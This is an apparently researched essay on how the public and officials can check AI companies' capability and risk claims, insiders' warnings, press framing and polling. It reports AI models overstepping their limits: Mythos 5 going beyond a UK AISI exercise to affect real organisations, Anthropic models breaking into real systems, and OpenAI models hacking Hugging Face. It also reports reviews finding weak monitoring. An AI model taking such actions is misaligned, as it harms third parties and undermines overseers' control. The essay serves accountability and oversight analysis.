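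The warning combined a capability claim, that GPT-2 wrote unusually fluent text, with a forecast that people would misuse it. Outsiders could soon check the capability, since OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Two recent graduates of Brown University also published their own copy of the full-size model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of articles GPT-2 had written. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, and a version half its size, which was already public, scored 6.72. By then, withholding the full model did little to protect people. OpenAI released it on 5 November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

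People who doubt AI companies still cite GPT-2 as a case of crying wolf, but they might have doubted the companies without it. The best evidence that the episode damaged trust would be a survey of trust in such warnings before and after 2019, and there doesn't seem to be one. The episode also gave people little reason to lose trust. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong, and such a tentative forecast should do little harm to its author's credibility when nothing happens.

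OpenAI kept using the method. In September 2026 it announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first, as Axios reported. Three months later, US officials changed their security advice, partly because of what OpenAI and other AI companies had told them in private. GPT-2 evidently hadn't ruined OpenAI's standing with those officials. But they could check its claims, so their response doesn't show whether the public became harder to convince.

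### Mythos, held back for its hacking ability

OpenAI had no product to sell in early 2019, so it gave up little revenue by withholding GPT-2. Anthropic gave up more in 2026 when it held back Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counted the delay among the safety measures that had cost the company most. He conceded that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for each. For example, a company short of computing power might want to delay an expensive model anyway.

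Outsiders could examine some of what Mythos had helped to produce without settling the question of motive. In July Anthropic published two attacks that its researchers had found using a preview version of the model. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a new attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither affects any system in use.

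Cryptography Engineering (2026) explains that the HAWK result is easier to check than the AES result. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, so Anthropic could send anyone the code and let them watch it recover keys and sign messages. The AES result is a subtle speed-up that can't be demonstrated this way. A computer can verify a formal proof of it, but a human expert still has to check that the proof is of the right theorem. Even a perfect check of either attack would not show how much of the work the model did and how much its researchers did.

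The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provided a different sort of check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes its exercise, in which a later version, Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

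Anthropic had warned about how Mythos could help a hacker. AISI discovered what the model might do when nobody had asked it to attack anyone real, a finding that is much harder to dismiss as marketing. But the conditions were unusual, because AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which it no longer does, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. With only 43 attempts, the true rate under those conditions could be from about 11% to 35%.

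### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

The public learned of the most serious capability claim of 2026 in pieces over six days. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on post-quantum cryptography, the newer encryption standards meant to survive quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack wasn't practical. On Wednesday, the NSA called for a faster move to those standards, citing private disclosures from AI companies about cryptography already in use. It did not say what the companies had found. Eight technology companies backed the call, while the NSA and two other US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

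Outsiders could not tell whether Wednesday's warning was about Monday's research. On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that it was not. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, quotes him as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Whitehouse would not name the algorithms. He said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

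On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, and they do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Both companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and named no algorithms. They also moved the migration of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

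This claim deserves much more belief than an announcement that someone has broken a code usually does when no working is shown, mainly because people with the skill to refute it endorsed it after seeing material that the public hadn't. Suppose a reader began with even odds that the discovery was real, and thinks the NCSC would publicly call a real discovery valid 60% of the time, since it might prefer to keep quiet, and a mistaken one valid 2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 30, as high as for the document in the regulator's table, and her estimate rises to about 97%.

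How much the British confirmation adds to the American claim depends on what the NCSC did with the information. If its mathematicians worked through the argument themselves, their verdict corroborates the claim even though the Americans supplied the argument, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who provides it. If the NCSC only passed on the NSA's conclusion, its confirmation adds little, and the reader's 2% was too low. It is unclear from Whitehouse's remarks which happened.

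The companies' conduct also supports the claim, because bringing forward a large migration by years is expensive, although security experts were already recommending the move for other reasons. It also helps that two rivals each found something, and their findings confirm each other if they found the same weakness, but the wording leaves that unclear. If they found different weaknesses, each has only one discoverer, and the case for it depends more heavily on the governments.

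The public still has to take the reassurance on trust. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reads the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent, but everyone offering that reassurance also wanted to prevent a panic. Cryptocurrencies had plunged that week, and a US official told Caputo and colleagues that people "don't need to hoard food". The companies are aiming for mid-2027, while the NCSC kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The companies may be more cautious or better placed to move fast, but an outsider can't rule out that they know something that makes 2030 too late.

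The public also has to trust the companies about the part AI played. Whitehouse confirmed the discovery, but when asked who had made it, he referred the question to the NSA. The companies wrote that their researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models". That description would fit a model that did everything alone or one that only helped a mathematician with the algebra. So there is strong evidence that the weaknesses exist, but weaker evidence for the claim that AI systems can now find them.

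### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic regularly publishes a report on how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In the 186-page August 2026 edition, the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on claims such as "Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely", which almost no one outside the company can test.

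METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, was allowed to read the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

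The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, the reviewers thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally expert reader with only the public version would have overrated the monitoring. The overall rating stayed at "low", but the reasons for it matter. If a model is harmless because it is weak, the next model may not be harmless.

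METR's later work at Anthropic revealed a similar gap between public and private evidence. According to the public edition of the August report, AI had sped up Anthropic's research by a large amount, but less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version added "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. The public wording matched the company's central estimate but left out this important doubt. METR, which had the private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

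Outside evidence can also support a company's conclusion when the company's own report is unconvincing. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's previous report, from February, and found several faults, including a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Based on the report alone, METR would probably have rejected the claim that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the claim because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research.

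Preparing material for an outside reviewer can reveal problems before the reviewer reads any of it. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff, while assembling material to share with METR, then found a set of records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

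Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, and the review is critical enough to make that easy to believe. But readers never see vetoed reviews, so the published ones can't show how companies generally use this power.

Under the terms in place by November, Anthropic could no longer block METR's main conclusions, but it redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave the public with METR's conclusions and little of the reasoning behind them.

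In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. He adds that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a narrower standard, that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Gyges is right that friendship, like money, can bias a reviewer. Still, METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic on several points that the company would have preferred to win, which is some evidence that the ties have not silenced it.

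### Four ways of checking

| Form of checking | Example | Time | Secrecy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published method | The HAWK attack | Hours to run, but longer for a subtle result | None, so attackers can read it too | Anyone with the skill can check |
| Test by a government institute | AISI's 43 attempts with Mythos 5 | Anthropic's own analysis came 11 weeks after AISI's report | The institute can publish results, but few people can repeat the test | A public body, though it needs the company to supply the model |
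| Confidential review | METR at Anthropic; the NSA and NCSC on cryptography | METR had 11 weeks of access | High, since readers get the verdict without most of the evidence | The company controls METR's access; spy agencies have secrets of their own to protect |
| Visible incident | OpenAI's models hacking Hugging Face | Quick if the victim notices, months if nobody does | Little, once the victim speaks | The victim has its own records |

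A published method is the best of these for persuading strangers, but nobody could responsibly publish a practical attack on the encryption that banks use. For such claims, a confidential review is often the only responsible option, and the choice of reviewer matters. Unlike METR, a government agency does not depend on the company's goodwill, so the NSA could contradict Anthropic without its permission. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it has its own reasons to keep a weakness secret.

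A test by a government institute falls between publication and confidential review. The institute uses the model directly, whereas METR's autumn assessment relied on records and interviews, and METR never asked to use the unreleased models, according to Brinsa. A short test can miss behaviour that shows up in months of records, but it can also reveal something that nobody at the company thought to record.

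After an incident, people no longer have to decide whom to trust. OpenAI conceded in a report that it could have reacted sooner to the attack on Hugging Face (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on rogue AI, where METR's president discussed the attack (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Nobody there had to take an insider's word that such an attack was possible. But an incident can persuade people only after someone has been harmed, and it may go unnoticed. The break-in of January 2026 came to light only in August, and only because of a review.

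Cotra (2026), who works in AI evaluation, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators conducting confidential reviews should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. She accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would also let outsiders tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Her proposal would have helped readers of the November assessment, but the evidence they lacked was what Anthropic was least willing to release.

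### Why a forecast escapes all four

Each of these methods needs something that already exists, such as an algorithm, a model, a set of records or a break-in, so none of them can check a forecast like Coxon's. METR's "low" assessment covers models that existed in July 2026 and has no bearing on whether a model built in 2029 will escape control.

Outsiders can still check the premises of a forecast. Coxon feared that AI would speed up its own development, and METR's staff mostly judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. That makes one step of his argument more plausible. But the staff would not have been surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 times or 3 times, so progress that used to take two years might now take anything from 8 to 18 months, even if the pace held steady. Measuring speed also cannot show whether the resulting systems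 would try to harm anyone. Cotra thinks the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to put a confident upper limit on the risk, even over a period of months.

Some claims that sound like capability claims are partly forecasts. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays an Axios report about what AI companies had told the agency in private. Whitehouse's confirmation that a discovery was valid does not cover this claim. A mathematician can check a weakness that somebody has found, but not a break that somebody expects to achieve with more computing power.

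## News coverage of insiders and its effect on opinion

Many people learn about an insider's warning from a news story, after a reporter has decided which facts to put first. Communication researchers call this kind of choice framing. The political scientist Robert Entman defined framing in 1993 as selecting some parts of a subject and making them more noticeable, which favours one view of what the problem is, who caused it and what to do about it.

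Suppose an engineer loses a promotion, then resigns three weeks later and says that her company skipped a safety test. Two news stories could report the same facts but shift readers' attention by opening with different ones. Readers of a story that opens with the skipped test will focus on the company and want to know whether anybody can produce the results, while readers of one that opens with the lost promotion will focus on the engineer and wonder what she wants.

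In a 1997 experiment, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed students one of two television reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. Students who saw the rally framed as a free speech issue were more willing to let the Klan hold one than students who saw it framed as a public order issue. In 2001, James Druckman tested the same two frames in articles that he attributed to either the New York Times or the National Enquirer, a tabloid. The frames changed opinions only when readers thought the article came from the Times. Druckman and Dennis Chong later found that opposing frames of similar strength largely cancel out when people see both. A hostile profile should therefore hurt an insider most when readers trust the paper and see nothing else about her.

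### From the allegation to the person

*Journalism, accountability and the possibilities for structural critique* (Wahl-Jorgensen and Hunt, 2012) analysed how British national newspapers covered whistleblowers between 1997 and 2009. The newspapers took whistleblowers seriously and mostly wrote about them in neutral or positive terms. They gave the most attention to disclosures that fitted the existing news agenda. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon's post benefited in a similar way from the anger over data centres.

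Favourable articles don't show that newspapers treat most insiders kindly, because editors usually don't run stories about insiders they find unconvincing. Readers of a favourable article may also doubt the warning, since they can admire the insider's courage and still think she misread the data.

Wahl-Jorgensen and Hunt also found that reporters portrayed whistleblowers as heroic and selfless, which helped make their claims of wrongdoing seem legitimate. This helps an insider at first, but it makes belief in her claim depend on her character. At least a third of the successful whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had a grudge. Readers who believed an insider because she seemed selfless may stop believing her when they learn of a grudge, even though her evidence, such as test logs, hasn't changed.

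Coverage of the two best-known American leakers of the 2010s often focused on their personalities and personal lives, including details that had no bearing on whether the leaked files were genuine. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic files. A New York Times profile in August 2010 began with how classmates in Oklahoma and Wales had made fun of her for being a geek and for being gay. In June 2013, days after Edward Snowden's first documents appeared, a New Yorker writer called him "a grandiose narcissist who deserves to be in prison".

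Jie Qin's 2015 study *Hero on Twitter, Traitor on News* compared the words that Twitter users and professional journalists used around Snowden's name. Twitter users tended to connect him with other whistleblowers and personal privacy, while journalists connected him with national security and international relations. Some commentators were mainly interested in the press itself. *Whistleblowers and journalistic ideals*, a close reading of commentary on the Snowden affair, examines how the argument over his revelations became an argument about the purpose of journalism.

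News coverage shifts from the warning to the insider partly because the insider is easier to report on. A reporter can telephone an insider's old classmates in an afternoon, but may never get to see the system the insider is warning about. Readers also find it easier to form an opinion about a person than about a surveillance programme.

Personal facts about an insider matter when they change how likely she would be to give the warning if there were no danger. Her childhood hardly ever matters in this way, but it matters a great deal whether she had access to the test results and whether she stands to gain from a fall in the share price.

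### The dossier on Jeffrey Wigand

Jeffrey Wigand was head of research at the cigarette company Brown & Williamson until it fired him in 1993. In a deposition in November 1995, he testified that the company's former chief executive had lied to Congress by denying that he believed nicotine was addictive. Wigand had already recorded an interview for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, but CBS held it back because its lawyers feared a lawsuit. CBS aired the interview on 4 February 1996, after the Wall Street Journal had published parts of his testimony.

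Brown & Williamson hired investigators to look into Wigand's past and offered journalists the resulting 500-page file, which had sections on his alleged lies, thefts and mental state. The company was inviting reporters to write about whether he was a decent man instead of what it knew about nicotine.

The Journal checked the main allegations against Wigand before deciding what the story was. On 1 February 1996 it reported that the evidence for many of the serious ones was scant or contradictory, and that some were demonstrably untrue, including a claim that he had pleaded guilty to shoplifting. Its story was about a company that had compiled a dossier on its chief critic. A paper that printed the allegations beside Wigand's denial would also have been accurate, but only about what each side had said.

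Wigand was cleared of shoplifting, but the charge could not have settled whether he was right about nicotine. Better evidence had come from Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm working for Brown & Williamson, who had secretly copied thousands of pages of the company's papers. Researchers at the University of California published analyses of them in July 1995. In a 1963 memo, the company's general counsel had written that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". That evidence did not depend on Wigand's character, so even a reader who believed the whole dossier could accept it. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major cigarette companies, including Brown & Williamson, had deceived the public for decades about smoking and nicotine.

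Insiders can't generally count on reporting like the Journal's. The paper had the staff to check court records in several places, and Wigand was already famous enough to justify the effort. If an AI company briefs reporters against a former employee, the story may be a single paragraph in which an unnamed person "familiar with the matter" calls her a poor performer, and no reporter will spend a month checking the claim.

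### Frances Haugen and direct knowledge

Frances Haugen, a product manager who left Facebook in May 2021, stayed anonymous for the first three weeks of news coverage of the documents she leaked. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them on 13 September. Haugen identified herself on *60 Minutes* on 3 October and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Later that month, a group of other news organisations published more stories from the same files. Until October, reporters covering the leak had little to write about except the findings of Facebook's own researchers.

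During the hearing, a Facebook spokesman posted that Haugen had "no direct knowledge" of child safety and Instagram "from her work at Facebook". The company added that she had worked there for less than two years, managed nobody, and never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives.

Haugen agreed that she had not worked on child safety. This would have been a serious weakness if she had had no documents, but the employees who wrote hers had studied the subject directly, and their findings did not depend on her role. Like the engineer who finds an access log in a shared folder, she was a second-hand source who had the original records.

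Facebook's stronger reply was about the research. The Journal had reported, citing an internal slide, that 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook published the slides with its own notes. It pointed out that some of the studies were small, and that for 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, teenage girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than that it made things worse. Body image was the exception. This was a fair objection to the broadest version of the charge, but girls' opinions of how Instagram affects them can't establish whether it actually helps or harms them.

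Because the slides were public, outsiders could judge the argument about them on its merits, while the argument about Haugen's rank gave them only Haugen herself to examine. An AI company's reply to an insider can be classified the same way, by whether it would still matter if a stranger had found the documents.

### Four headlines from September 2026

Coxon supplied no documents, so reporters had to rely on his words, his background and other people's reactions. Four headlines illustrate how they did this. Two are from Fortune, where Nolan and Lichtenberg covered the story. The other two are The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* and *'AI could kill us all'* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The National. This is a convenience sample, far too small to show how common any frame was.

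| Headline | What comes first | What it calls Coxon | "Whistleblower", "doomer" or "marketing" | His age or pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan, 9 September | His resignation | Anthropic researcher | None of them | Neither |
| The Next Web | His resignation | Anthropic researcher | None of them | Neither |
| The National, 10 September | The words "AI could kill us all" | Anthropic researcher, with his name | None of them | Neither |
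| Lichtenberg, 10 September | The size of the reaction | Nothing, since he isn't mentioned | "Doomer" | Neither |

Three of the headlines are about the warning itself. The fourth is about the public's response, and "doomer" places Coxon in a movement that many readers already have an opinion about. The two Fortune headlines appeared within about a day of each other, so a single outlet can use more than one frame.

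Other headlines differed from these four. Axios called Coxon a whistleblower and led with the equity he gave up, which invites readers to judge his sincerity. "Whistleblower" also suggests that he exposed something hidden, but Krietzberg denied that he had. Serazio's headline called talk of extinction a sales pitch. Forlini wrote that Coxon "claims" AI could kill everyone, while Nolan described him as "warning" of danger. People normally warn of things that exist, so "warning" implies more trust in the speaker than "claims" does. An experiment could test whether the verb makes any difference by showing readers stories that are otherwise identical.

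Someone who saw only the headlines would have missed both the best corroboration and the best reason for caution, which appeared in the stories themselves. The Next Web gave Coxon's age, 27, in its first sentence, but it also reported his three years at the two companies, which are better evidence of what he could have seen. It explained that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, not that it was fake. It also cautioned that Hubinger's estimate was personal, and that a subjective probability for something that has never happened is not a measurement. Nolan reported the support from Coxon's colleagues in her fifth paragraph.

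### Availability cascades

Kuran and Sunstein introduced the idea of availability cascades in 1999 to explain why governments sometimes spend heavily on small risks and neglect larger ones. Psychologists had found that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of an example. When the news covers a danger often, examples come to mind quickly, so the danger seems more likely. People then talk about it more, which leads to more news coverage.

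Repeating a claim can make people somewhat more likely to believe it, even without vivid examples. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, both true and false.

Kuran and Sunstein described two ways people influence each other during a cascade. Some people know little about a risk and reasonably take other people's belief in it as evidence. Others say what will win approval, whatever they privately think of the danger.

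Suppose people decide one after another whether to believe a warning that is as likely to be true as false. Each has a private impression that is right two-thirds of the time. Each also sees what everyone before them decided, but not why.

1. The first person goes by her own impression.
2. The second person does the same if the two agree. If they disagree, the evidence is balanced, and suppose he then trusts his own impression.
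3. If the first two people both believed the warning, the third should believe it even if her own impression is against it, because she is outnumbered two to one.
4. The fourth person learns nothing from the third, who would have believed the warning in any case. He therefore faces the same choice as she did and also believes it, and so does everyone after him.

If the first two people disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third decides as if they were first. With these numbers, the crowd ends up believing something false, or rejecting something true, 20% of the time. A million believers provide no more evidence than two people who agreed independently, which is a likelihood ratio of 2 × 2 = 4, far below the 30 that the regulator assigned to a document.

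True and false warnings spread the same way in a cascade, though true ones are more likely to start spreading. Something somewhat similar happened when analysts took each other's confidence as support for Curveball's reports. To stop a cascade from going wrong, someone has to reveal private information, not just a verdict. Hubinger, Marks and Benton did this when they confirmed what their colleagues believe, but the people who only reposted Coxon did not.

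The second kind of influence, through approval, may matter more for politicians. Lichtenberg relates it to the "Overton window", the range of positions a politician can safely hold in public. If Coxon's post widened that range, senators could say things they had already thought in private. Their statements would then be evidence that these views had become safer to express, but perhaps not that the senators had changed their minds.

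The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that national security professionals strongly agreed in an anonymous survey that AI regulation should be mandatory, but that their agreement had not led to broad public calls for it. This suggests a gap between private and public opinion.

### Whether opinion moved

Quinnipiac University has the cleanest before-and-after comparison because it asked Americans the same question in March and September 2026. In March, 55% of 1,397 adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and 34% expected more good than harm (Roser, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, 2026). In the September poll, released three weeks after Coxon's post, the figures were 53% and 34% (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

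There is no sign that the warnings of early September made Americans more pessimistic about AI in their own lives. But the question isn't about extinction, and someone who uses a chatbot for recipes could become much more afraid of superintelligence while still expecting to benefit from AI in daily life.

Several pollsters also asked about the speed of AI development.

| Pollster and dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
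|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

The September figure comes from interviews with 2,140 adults and has a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The answers were "too fast", "about right" and "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). The figure is lower than the one YouGov (2026) found in May and almost the same as the one in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026).

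Comparisons between pollsters are rough, however. Pew's respondents could say they were not sure, and 16% did. Even YouGov's own results varied within weeks. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question three weeks after its May poll, the share of independents who thought AI was moving too fast fell from 69% to 59%. Nothing obvious had happened to reassure them, so the wording or chance probably explains most of the gap. A change of a few points between different pollsters' questions therefore can't be credited to Coxon or anyone else.

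Some polls suggest that opinion did change. In a survey of 18–21 September, reported in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If one party becomes more worried while the other becomes less so, the national figure can stay flat. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows signs of such a split over a longer period. The share of liberals concerned about that outcome rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

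The parties also differed more on AI's speed in the September poll than in the May poll. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. In the September AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought so. Trump's "hoax" remark in September might have reassured some Republicans, but the difference between the two pollsters' methods could account for much of the drop among Republicans.

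### Changes before September

Polling over a longer period shows how much opinion moves without a famous resignation. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Hinton didn't leave Google until the following month, so his warning can't have caused that concern. By March 2025, after Hinton, Leike and Kokotajlo had all spoken, the figure had fallen to 37%. YouGov (2025) found that it had risen to 43% by June, although no insider's warning that spring drew as much attention as Coxon's.

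Over the same years, Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center (2026) gives these shares who were more concerned:

| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Nearly all the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared and millions of people tried it. Hinton resigned in the same period, and there was a lot of other news about AI. The figure then stayed within two points for three years, through the departures at OpenAI and the start of the backlash against data centres. The next survey to include this question would be a good test of whether the autumn of 2026 was different.

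### What people agree to when they say they are worried

In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) when asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" The wording makes it easy to express concern, since a person can be somewhat concerned that something could potentially happen while thinking it very unlikely.

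A question about probability gives lower figures. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). But in a Yahoo News and YouGov poll of October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, so a small difference in the wording or the sample may affect the result as much as a year of news.

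Jain's poll also shows that people can believe a warning about AI without making the issue a priority. Only 6% of the voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

Most people may also have a different danger in mind from the one Coxon described. Coxon was mainly afraid of AI agents harming humanity on their own. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 33% of respondents were more concerned about that, and 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity.

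A Public First poll for Politico came closer to measuring whether people believed the warnings. It surveyed 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September, less than a week after the post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn of extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

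That poll asked about leaders, not employees, so it is probably only a rough guide to how people see someone like Coxon. In Quinnipiac's September poll, only 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. If the two polls describe the same public, at least a quarter of Americans distrust these executives in general but think they are sincere about this. People may find a statement more believable when it goes against the speaker's own product. Neither poll asked whether the leaders were right.

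### A survey of professional receivers

Officials' opinions may matter more than the public's because officials can demand documents. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, put 70 questions to national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired flag officers. It published the results on 2 September, six days before Coxon resigned. The Future of Life Institute, which wants strict controls on AI, supported the work, and the Forecasting Research Institute helped run it.

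Survey respondents were already worried about AI. Forty percent gave it at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that kills at least 10 million people by 2050. A third expected AI to be irreversibly beyond human control within ten years, and 61% thought the actual risk was at or above the most they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI.

The survey closed before the AI companies' models broke out of their tests in the summer, so none of these results can be a response to those events. They are a baseline, and the most useful next step would be to put the same questions to the same people again. The specialist sections would be harder to learn much from, because only 25 to 42 experts completed them. With 42 people, a figure of 57% could easily be 42% or 72% in the wider profession.

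In the written answers, one respondent described the policy community as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality", and others complained that it depends on the industry for expertise. If they are right, a security official who reads about an insider's warning may be no better able to judge it than other readers, and may ask the insider's former employer for help.

### One warning among many causes

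Polls like these can't isolate the effect of one post. Between Quinnipiac's March and September surveys, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand AI employees signed the July letter, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, and the president dismissed the danger. If the figure had jumped, any of these events could have been the cause. It barely moved, but that may be because some of them offset each other.

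The polls are also too small to detect modest effects. If Quinnipiac's September sample was about as large as its March one, chance alone could shift the difference between the two results by almost four points either way, so the recorded fall of two points is compatible with a true rise of nearly two. A rise of that size would represent more than four million adults, a large number to persuade in three weeks but too few for the polls to detect.

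Snowden's disclosures may not have caused all of the shift in opinion that polls recorded after them. In January 2010, 63% of American voters told Quinnipiac that the government's anti-terrorism policies did not go far enough to protect the country, and 25% said they went too far in restricting civil liberties. In July 2013, a month after his first disclosures, 40% said the policies did not go far enough and 45% said they went too far. But the first poll took place three and a half years before the second, and less than three weeks after a man had tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit, when fear of terrorism was unusually high.

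Some pollsters may already have better evidence about Coxon. The Economist and YouGov run a survey nearly every week, so they could have asked a question on AI both before and after 8 September. Researchers could compare people who answered just before the post with similar people who answered just after it. It would be better to interview the same people twice and ask the second time whether they had heard of Coxon. However, people who follow AI news closely would be more likely to have heard of him and may already have been more worried. Either comparison would still measure the effect of all that week's news, including Hubinger's reply and the television interviews. Separating the effect of the post from that of the coverage would take an experiment that shows some people only one of them.

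## What the law lets an AI insider disclose, and to whom

Forlini faulted Coxon for sharing no emails and naming no project. But the contracts that AI employees sign would lead them to leave out such details even if they had proof.

A confidentiality agreement forbids an employee to disclose company secrets, such as test logs, even if she adds no criticism, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids her to criticise the company, even if she uses only public facts. An insider who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can still say that the monitoring failed, but she can't show anyone the log. If she has signed both, she can't do either.

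### OpenAI's exit terms

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and anyone who signed could not admit that the agreement existed. Kokotajlo, who risked his shares by refusing, had little legal help. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that OpenAI backed down because of press coverage. It then released former employees from the promise, except those it had promised not to criticise in return.

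Because the terms were secret, they misled outsiders as well as silencing insiders. Anyone who watched staff leave OpenAI before May 2024 might have been reassured by their silence, not knowing that former staff could lose their shares for speaking out.

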